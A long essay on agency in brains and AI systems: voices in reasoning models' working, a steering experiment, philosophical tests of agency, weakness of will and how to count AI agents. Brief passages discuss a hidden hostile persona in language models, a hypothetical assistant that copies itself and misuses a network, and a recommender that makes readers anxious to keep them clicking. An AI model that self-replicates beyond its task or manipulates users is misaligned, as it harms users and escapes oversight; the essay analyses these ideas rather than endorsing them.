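Researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including one from the same family as each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the written reasoning. After controlling for the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of each problem, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model from its family to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. The gaps for QwQ-32B were larger, at 46, 38 and 34 points. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of these behaviors on harder problems.

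The judge also counted the apparent speakers and described their personalities. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives in its working, including an inventive one that proposed new wordings and a strict one that objected to adding "deep-seated" because the original didn't contain it. It found only one in the ordinary model's working. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but not that a change of tone in one model's working marks a new speaker, since a person thinking alone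 also writes "but wait".

Counting voices can't show that they help, so Kim and colleagues also intervened in a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They picked a feature that is active for expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation, and raised or lowered it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 give 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

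Raising the feature increased the model's accuracy on 1,024 such problems from 27.1% to 54.8%. All four conversational behaviours measured became more frequent, and the model also checked its work and backtracked more. Raising a randomly chosen conversational feature helped too, but only by about 4 percentage points more than raising a random feature unrelated to conversation.

Lowering the feature made the model's written reasoning flatter and less like a debate, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. If the debate were responsible for most of the model's ability in this game, suppressing it should have reduced accuracy more. Perhaps some of the debate survived, or the model was already doing most of its useful work without it. The increase in accuracy might also have another explanation. "Oh!" often comes just before someone corrects a mistake, so the feature might make the model check its arithmetic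 more often, with the appearance of a second speaker as a side effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that part of the effect came through checking and similar habits, but that a larger part did not. Their estimate depends on a statistical model and on another language model's counts of how often the checking occurred.

They also ran a training experiment with two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown and on identifying misinformation. The reward depended only on correct answers and correct formatting, but self-questioning and shifts of perspective still increased. Models that had first practised on dialogue-like reasoning improved faster than models that had first practised on monologues, especially early in training. This fits the idea that dialogue is a useful form for reasoning, at least in small models on these tasks.

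### What a voice lacks

Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that simulates social exchange, so they don't claim that the model contains several learners. The strict voice that objects to "deep-seated" has no memory of its own. The same weights produce its words and those of the inventive voice, and both voices draw on the same text. When training rewards a correct answer, it adjusts those shared weights, so the strict voice doesn't learn separately from having made a correct objection.

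The text is a kind of memory, since a voice that objects early can refer back to its objection later. All the voices have full access to this memory, just as Ainslie's interests share one person's memory. But a reward sustains each of Ainslie's interests, and nothing in the training experiment rewards one voice more than another.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo use their theory of pooled subagents to derive that eliciting a benevolent persona from a language model induces an antagonistic counterpart. Writers on AI call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Logarithmic pooling shows how an opposite could arise. Suppose a model treats its users kindly 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, and we describe it as an equal pool of two personas. The pool's odds are the square root of the product of the personas' odds. If one persona is kind 99% of the time, with odds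 of 99 to 1, the other's odds must be 81/99, so it is kind only 45% of the time. If the first is kind 99.9% of the time, the second is kind only about 7.5% of the time.

The second persona becomes hostile here only because the model's overall behaviour stays the same. Training that makes a model kinder also changes its overall behaviour, so a hostile persona need not appear. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also derive that, to a first approximation, calling up the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than only strengthening the good one. This is a useful hypothesis for people who train models, but the hostile persona may exist only in the calculation, since the theory can divide one distribution in many ways.

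### Memories, teaching signals and arbitrators

The features that make the brain's systems look separate are spread unevenly across these cases:

| System | Separate memories | Separate teaching signals | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner per need (Dulberg and colleagues) | Yes, one network each | Yes, one reward each | Only a sum |
| Five game-playing networks (Jang and Kim) | Yes | Partly: separate errors, but the same score | Yes, based on recent errors |
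| Search robots (Shan and colleagues) | Yes, one table of values each | Partly: separate errors, but the same reward | Yes, between planner and model-free learner |
| Two strategies in a small transformer (Singh and colleagues) | Partly: facts in the weights or in the input, with a shared second layer | No | No, training sets the balance |
| Voices in a reasoning model (Kim and colleagues) | No | No | No |

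The search robots most resemble the textbook account of the brain, because their designers copied it. In the brain theories, the planner learns its map from the state prediction error, but the robots' map only records where each move led last time, and the robots use the error only to rate the planner. None of these systems has a learner that strengthens an action merely because the agent repeated it, as the tail of the striatum may do in mice.

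The engineered modules are also probably more separate than the brain's systems. An engineer can delete one of Dulberg's four networks and leave the other three unchanged, but planned and stored values in the brain seem to overlap. The small transformer matches this overlap more closely, since its strategies share parts and one helps the other to form.

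## Whether the parts act, the whole acts, or neither

Separate memories and teaching signals are evidence of how many learning systems a brain or a program contains, but not of whether any of them acts. The minimal condition that a thermostat nearly meets is too weak to settle this, because most of the candidates meet it. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests for very different cases, from a bird pecking at pellets to a person keeping a promise.

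### What it takes to act

Dickinson and Pérez's test, which checks whether an action depends on what it achieves and on whether the animal wants that result, fits rats best. *Discovering Agents* (2022) extends the first half of this test to any system. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would choose differently if its actions affected the world differently, and the paper gives algorithms for finding such systems through causal experiments. A researcher might swap the effects of two buttons, let the system adapt, and check whether its choices swap too. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, defining an agent by its ability to model what its possible actions would lead to.

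Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well and often by treating it as though it does. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that this view makes agency depend on the observer. He treats a successful explanation of this kind as evidence that the thing really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

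Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a bird acts when it pecks at red pellets because it has learned to do so in response to an inner state that accompanies them. Butlin points out that a program that labels photographs meets this condition, since training links the internal pattern that pandas produce to the label "panda". But the program isn't pursuing anything, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner's outputs do affect its next input, and it can learn to choose something that brings no immediate reward because of what it makes possible later. For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned what to do through a process sensitive to how its outputs affect its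 later inputs. A heart has a function, since it can work well or badly, but it has no goal because it hasn't learned what to do in this way.

Other tests require a living thing. Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argued in 2022 that an organism as a whole can cause its own actions, partly because it integrates its parts and has standards that belong to the whole. Enactivists, who explain minds by how living things maintain themselves, are stricter. According to Fourie (*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, 2026), they require a system to mark its own boundary, get its standards from what it needs to go on existing, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. Researchers who applied these conditions to current language models concluded that the models are not agents.

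Christine Korsgaard and Michael Bratman focus on how a person keeps herself unified. Korsgaard argues that someone with conflicting desires has to settle on a single course because she has only one body to act with, and that she acts as one agent when she chooses on a principle she regards as her own. Bratman emphasises plans, which he thinks make up much of the standpoint from which a person acts. If someone intends to visit a friend on Saturday, that intention keeps her from reconsidering the visit every day and lets her fit other choices, such as buying a ticket, around it.

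The last test comes from List and Philip Pettit's work on groups. They argue that a firm, a court or a state can be an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. By this test, an agent can have other agents as its parts.

### The candidates in a brain

| Test | Model-free controller | Planner | Arbitrator | Interest (Ainslie) | Whole animal |
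|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts to an action's present value and effect | Only by repeating the action | Yes | No | Partly | Often |
| Beliefs and desires help to explain it | A little | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned from interaction to pursue a goal | Yes | Yes, if it learned its own map | Probably not | Disputed | Yes |
| Is a living organism | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unites its parts by plans or principles | No | No | No | No | People do, rats probably don't |
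| Is a group with beliefs and aims of its own | No | No | No | No | Disputed |

The model-free controller fails the first test and passes the third. It does not adjust when the pellets go bad, but it learned to value the lever because pressing it led to food. Butlin gives this learning history more weight than present flexibility. He counts a trained program as an agent after its engineers have turned off its learning, because its choices still result from the right kind of learning.

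But this applies only if a habit is a cached value. Butlin imagines recording everything a reinforcement learner does and training a second system to copy it. The copy makes the same choices, but he denies that it is an agent, because its training supplied the correct outputs and was never sensitive to their consequences. The habit learner that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig describe is close to such a copy of the goal-directed system. So by Butlin's test, whether a rat's habits are the work of an agent depends partly on whether the dopamine signals behind them carry reward errors or action errors, and an experiment can settle which they carry.

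The planner raises a different problem because it doesn't set R, the worth of each result; the rat's hunger or sickness does. If we took the planner out of the rat and set R to 1 for bricks, it would plan just as skilfully to get bricks. So, like a thermostat, it seems to have a target but no goal of its own. An enactivist would add that what the planner achieves affects its own survival only through the rat.

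This argument may exclude too much, because the rat didn't choose its hunger either. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, stresses that any reinforcement learner needs a reward function before it can learn anything, whether a designer or biology supplies it. So if the planner has no goal because its standard comes from outside, the rat may have none either. The two still differ, because the rat goes hungry when the plan fails. If having a goal requires having something at stake, the planner has no goal, but if it requires only a standard that guides what one learns and does, the planner has as much of a goal as a chess program does.

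The arbitrator of the 2014 theory fails most of the tests because it never learns which balance between the systems brings more reward. If a brain learns how useful planning is in each setting, as the students in the spaceship experiment may have done, its arbitrator comes closer to passing. Butlin excludes programs that only learn which of several fixed options brings the most reward, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. An arbitrator that learns might pass, because choosing to plan changes what the animal does next and therefore where it ends up.

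An interest in whiskey persists because it leads to drinking, which is rewarding. But something can persist because of its effects without having a purpose. Butlin cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose, which persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, yet has no function. The interest differs from the leak because reward also shapes it. Excuses that lead to a drink become more common and other excuses disappear, which gives the surviving excuses a function. It is harder to say that the interest has a goal, because it uses the person's senses and memory rather than its own.

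### The case for the parts

The rat that avoids pellets but still presses for them is the best evidence for saying that the parts act. If we treat the whole rat as having one set of beliefs and desires, we wrongly predict that it will stop pressing. We predict better if we suppose that one part of the rat still treats the pellets as good. By Dennett's own standard, the explanation that mentions the part is the useful one. The lesion results also support this view.

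A person who thinks the whole rat acts can reply that attributing beliefs to the habit learner adds nothing. The value stored for a lever press, 0.75, predicts the pressing and how fast it will decline, while "it believes the pellets are good" doesn't predict the rate of decline. List takes the need for an intentional explanation as evidence of agency, and the habit learner's behavior doesn't need one. By this test, interests have a stronger claim to be agents, since nobody has a formula that predicts which excuse a drinker will find on a given night.

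Researchers can also easily mistake two goals of one animal for two systems, as the psychologist Agnes Moors points out in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, an online roundtable on Brains Blog. If a stressed person goes on eating when she is full, researchers may conclude that a habit has taken over. She may instead be eating to relieve the stress, and a test that makes only the food less attractive can't detect that. Moors thinks that goal-directed control is the default in people and that most inner conflicts are between goals. If so, the parts in a conflict are often just wants, which don't act.

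### The case for the organism

Only the whole rat can press a lever. The habit learner and the planner use the same eyes and paws, and neither can get food for itself alone. The organism also passes more of the tests for agency than any of its parts, including the test of having something at stake. Another argument, in the spirit of McDowell and Hornsby, is that we can ask a person why she did something and expect a reason. List similarly says that free will belongs to the person as an intentional agent and not to her brain, which is part of the hardware that implements her.

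In an older debate about whether corporations are agents, the philosopher Peter French argued that they are, because their rules and chain of command combine the intentions and acts of individual people into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members. On his view, only individual people have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist, and we treat corporations "as if" they had them. In a company, the members are clearly agents and the whole is in doubt, but in a brain this is reversed. Velasquez's objection therefore supports treating the whole organism as the agent, since whatever consciousness a person has belongs to her, and nobody has shown that her habit learner has any.

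The best objection to treating the whole animal as the agent is that "the rat did it" explains very little. It doesn't predict which lever a sickened rat will go on pressing, while the theory of two controllers is at least meant to. A defender can answer that the agent and the explanation need not be at the same level. For example, a driver brakes, but her tyres explain the length of the skid. This answer works as long as the whole agent's behaviour is roughly coherent. The less its actions fit together, the harder it is to say what the one agent wanted.

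### Unity by degrees

On a third view, neither the parts nor the whole has priority, because a mind's unity comes in degrees and has to be achieved. The two-controller evidence fits this view well, since rats often behave less like a single planner after long training. Ainslie's drinker becomes more coherent by treating tonight's glass as a precedent, and Wentworth and Lorell's diners do so by signing a contract.

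A standard example from the theory of group agency shows why the whole isn't simply the sum of its parts. A three-person board will hire a candidate only if she is both a good teacher and a good researcher. The first member thinks she is both, the second thinks she is only a good teacher, and the third thinks she is only a good researcher. Majorities therefore believe that she teaches well and that she does good research, but a majority opposes hiring her. If the board votes on each question separately, its views contradict its own rule. It can avoid this by letting the first two votes settle the third, but then it hires someone whom two of its three members would reject. List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure that meets a few modest conditions and works question by question can guarantee a consistent result. To keep its views consistent, a group must therefore sometimes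 hold a view that most of its members don't share.

The equivalent in a brain is a weighted mixture of planned and stored values that picks an option neither system ranks first. If the mixture also learns, remembers its choices and corrects them, we have reason to treat it as more than a place where two controllers interact.

The weak point of this view is its appeal to bargaining. Bratman has shown how two people can act together, say by painting a house, without any group mind, because each has plans that take account of the other's. This requires members who can plan, and a cache of stored values can't make or keep an agreement. So either the parts were already capable agents, as the first view holds, or they don't really bargain. Ainslie can avoid this problem more easily than most, because his bargainers are the same person at different times, and she can plan at each of those times.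 For the rat's controllers, "weighting" is a more accurate word than "bargaining".

### Davidson's toothbrush

The philosopher Donald Davidson described lying in bed and realising that he had forgotten to brush his teeth. He judged that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and sleep, but he got up and brushed them. Philosophers have usually called this weakness of will, meaning action against one's own judgement about what is best. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) discusses a dispute over whether the phrase ordinarily means this. Holton thinks that weak-willed people revise their resolutions when they shouldn't. Whatever the phrase means, Davidson's case is puzzling, because it seems obvious that someone who thinks they are free to do either of two actions will do the one they judge better, if they do either.

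Haas, who introduced the Brains Blog roundtable, solves the puzzle by revising a claim that seems obvious. She distinguishes a planning system, a habit system and a hardwired system of approach and withdrawal. Following the 2005 theory of the two controllers, she holds that the system with the most accurate estimates controls behaviour, whichever action it favours. On her account, people then try to do what that system values most.

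Suppose Davidson's planner estimates the value of sleep at 0.7 and of brushing his teeth at 0.4, each with a variance of 0.02. His stored values are 0.3 for sleep and 0.6 for brushing, each with a variance of 0.01, because he has brushed his teeth on thousands of evenings. The stored values have the smaller variance, so they determine what he does, and he gets up. If his judgement comes from the planner, as Haas assumes, he judges that sleep is best but gets up to brush his teeth, even though no part of him has malfunctioned.

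Haas's second kind of weakness involves the hardwired system. The philosopher J. L. Austin described helping himself to more than his share of an ice-cream pudding, calmly and even with finesse. Haas suggests that the pudding's strong appeal made his planner stop considering courses of action in which he didn't eat it, so he could still see that eating it would have bad consequences but had no alternative to compare it with.

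Haas's account can explain a case that a discounting model can't. Nora Heinzelmann, another contributor, imagines a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she would really prefer a good night's sleep. In the economists' framework, her order shows what she prefers, so the order and the statement can't both be genuine. They can both be genuine if she has several valuation systems. But Neil Levy doubts that such a conflict usually exists at the moment of action. He thinks a sign that a reward is available can change the judgement itself, so that the drinker who poured the whiskey had briefly come to think that tonight was an exception. He also doubts that people can tell by introspection which of these happened to them.

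Zina Ward objects to Haas's account because habits can take charge without any weakness of will. Someone who sets off for a friend's party and finds herself driving to work is absent-minded, not weak-willed. Haas therefore needs a further condition, perhaps that a weak-willed person judges, as she acts, that she shouldn't be doing it. Ward also argues that an explanation that relies on separate systems is only as strong as the evidence for them. The failed habit experiments in people and the monkey recordings suggest that this evidence is weaker than Haas's account needs.

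Sripada, also in the roundtable, thinks two parties aren't enough and adds a third, the Will. It usually follows judgement but doesn't have to, and it can restrain appetite but sometimes doesn't. He identifies it with what psychologists call cognitive control, the capacity to override automatic responses. Unconscious calculations weigh the benefits of using it against the drawbacks. If the Will works this way, it is less clear why we should call its result the person's decision, since she didn't knowingly weigh anything.

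Each view of the agent describes Davidson's lapse differently. If the parts act, his habit learner brushed his teeth while his planner objected. If the organism acts, Davidson brushed them, for a reason he had judged weaker. *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, Haas's longer treatment, supports this second description. The habit system that set the value was his own, so there is no reason to expect him to feel compelled. If unity comes in degrees, he was slightly less of a single agent than usual while he brushed. Bargaining explains Austin's pudding better than Davidson's case, since brushing one's teeth is hardly a temptation.

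### Who answers for the lapse

Blaming the habit learner would be pointless in practice. If Davidson's wife warns him that the light will wake her, the warning can change his planner's predictions, but the habit learner's stored values change only after he has got up and experienced the consequences. Only the whole person can hear the complaint, accept it and act on it, such as by brushing earlier. This is a good reason to hold the person responsible even if a part explains the lapse. Haas thinks habitual weakness can usually be remedied because the habit system keeps learning. She also suggests that accountability could be graded to match the kinds of weakness and degrees of compulsion, although her model doesn't require this.

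On List's account, free will requires that a person be an intentional agent, have alternatives, and control the action through her mental states. Control means that she wouldn't have acted without the relevant state and would still have acted in similar circumstances if she had it. Davidson's judgement didn't control his brushing. Something else of his did, and the three views disagree about whether a stored value counts as the right kind of mental state. He had more control than a sleepwalker but less than someone who follows a plan.

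Levy would also look outside the person. People often control themselves by avoiding temptation, which they can do only if they have some control over their surroundings. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till makes a lapse more likely, and Levy thinks it is unfair to blame only the shopper.

A more radical answer is that nobody is responsible. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, imagines an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. Unless it makes a mistake or doesn't know what its actions lead to, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to care about grapes either, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Adding a second reward function that selects the first doesn't help, because the second is then fixed instead. He concludes that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible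 for the bad things it does. He thinks the same holds for people if they are reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open question.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is a clearer excuse for bad aims than for lapses. It is about what an agent can do knowingly and competently. Someone who acts against her better judgement had the right aim by her own standard but failed to act on it. The argument leaves open whether she could have done better by that standard, which is what most people want to know when they blame someone for a broken resolution.

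### The same tests on machines

No artificial system passes the test that requires an agent to be alive. By Butlin's test, the clearest agents inside an AI system are modules such as the food learner in Dulberg and colleagues' grid world. That module learns from how moves later affect its own need, though it doesn't choose the moves alone.

In a common design, one component, the actor, picks actions, and another, the critic, learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. The critic on its own resembles the photograph labeller, since it only learns to give the right number. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies a standard rule for reading incentives off a causal diagram to this pair. The rule implies that neither component has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, because the actor is trained only to get a high score from the critic and the critic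 only to predict accurately. But the action changes the state and the state changes the reward, so the system as a whole intuitively does have that incentive. The paper proves that a model can replace the pair with a single agent whose utility is the reward and still correctly describe how the system responds to interventions. In this case a collective agent can have an aim that neither of its members has.

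In-context learning in the small transformer that labels characters fails Butlin's test for the same reason as the photograph program. The network's answer has no effect on the next question. Butlin extends this to large language models that have only learned to predict the next word, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs during that training. Such a model still fails the test when a user later has it write whole paragraphs, with each word feeding into the next, because it didn't learn to choose words for their effects.

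Reasoning models are different, since the reward for a correct answer teaches them to write early sentences that make one more likely, which is instrumental behaviour by Butlin's definition. The voices in their reasoning don't meet that definition, because they don't learn separately from the rest of the model. A strict, objecting voice does fairly well on Dennett's test, though, since we can predict what it will write next by treating it as a person with opinions. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may call acting for reasons. A reasoning model that compares two plans in writing might qualify, if the comparison determines what it does.

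The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose that a system is a minimal agent if it acts on beliefs and desires, its actions are coherent given its model of the world, and we can trace the causes of its actions. List identifies the agent as the system that the computer implements, not the chips or the program file.

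It can still be unclear how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and months later the police arrive because someone's network has been used illegally. We could count the eighteen assistants as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two purposes of counting. A "thin" identity connects each AI action to a responsible human. A "thick" identity picks out a stable unit with coherent goals, so that penalties fall on something they can deter.

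The proposed solution is a legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It holds money and computing power, and only AIs with its digital certificate can act for it. AIs that need those resources would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would run out of money. The AIs' unity would come from bargaining, with a law to enforce the bargain. This is a forecast about incentives, and nobody has yet observed AI systems organising themselves this way.

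Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. Corporations are the standard example of collective, legal, non-human agency. Individual legal agency for a non-human is among the controversial types. Under this classification, a court can attach consequences to an AI system without deciding whether it is a moral agent. But the classification doesn't define the boundaries between AI systems, so it needs something like thick identity to work.

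### When the parts don't settle the whole

If several learners share a system, none of them needs to have the training reward as its goal. In the grid world, no single module had the goal of keeping all four levels healthy. The reward is the goal of the actor and critic as a pair. Someone looking for a component whose goal is the training reward could therefore look in the right place and not find one.

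Such a system can also behave differently when none of its learners has changed. Suppose the food module values going left at 0.6 and right at 0.2, and the water module values them at 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 0.7 for left and 0.6 for right, so the creature goes left. If an engineer changes the system to multiply the water module's values by 1.5 before adding them, the totals become 0.75 and 0.8, and the creature goes right. Both modules still have the same values, so testing each one separately before and after the update would show no difference. Brains may change in the same way, since Davidson would have stayed in bed if some unusual feature of the evening had made his stored values less reliable than his planning.

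Evidence about one part of a system is weak evidence about what the whole will do. For example, a news service might have a critic that predicts how many articles a reader will open and an actor that shows the headline with the highest prediction. A calm headline leads the reader to open 10 articles. An alarming one leads her to open 14, because it leaves her anxious and she keeps checking. An inspector could find that the critic's predictions are accurate, that the actor follows them, and that no component aims to make people anxious. The service would still show the alarming headline. To discover that this choice depends on making readers anxious, the inspector would have to change how anxiety affects reading, retrain the whole system and see whether it chose different headlines.
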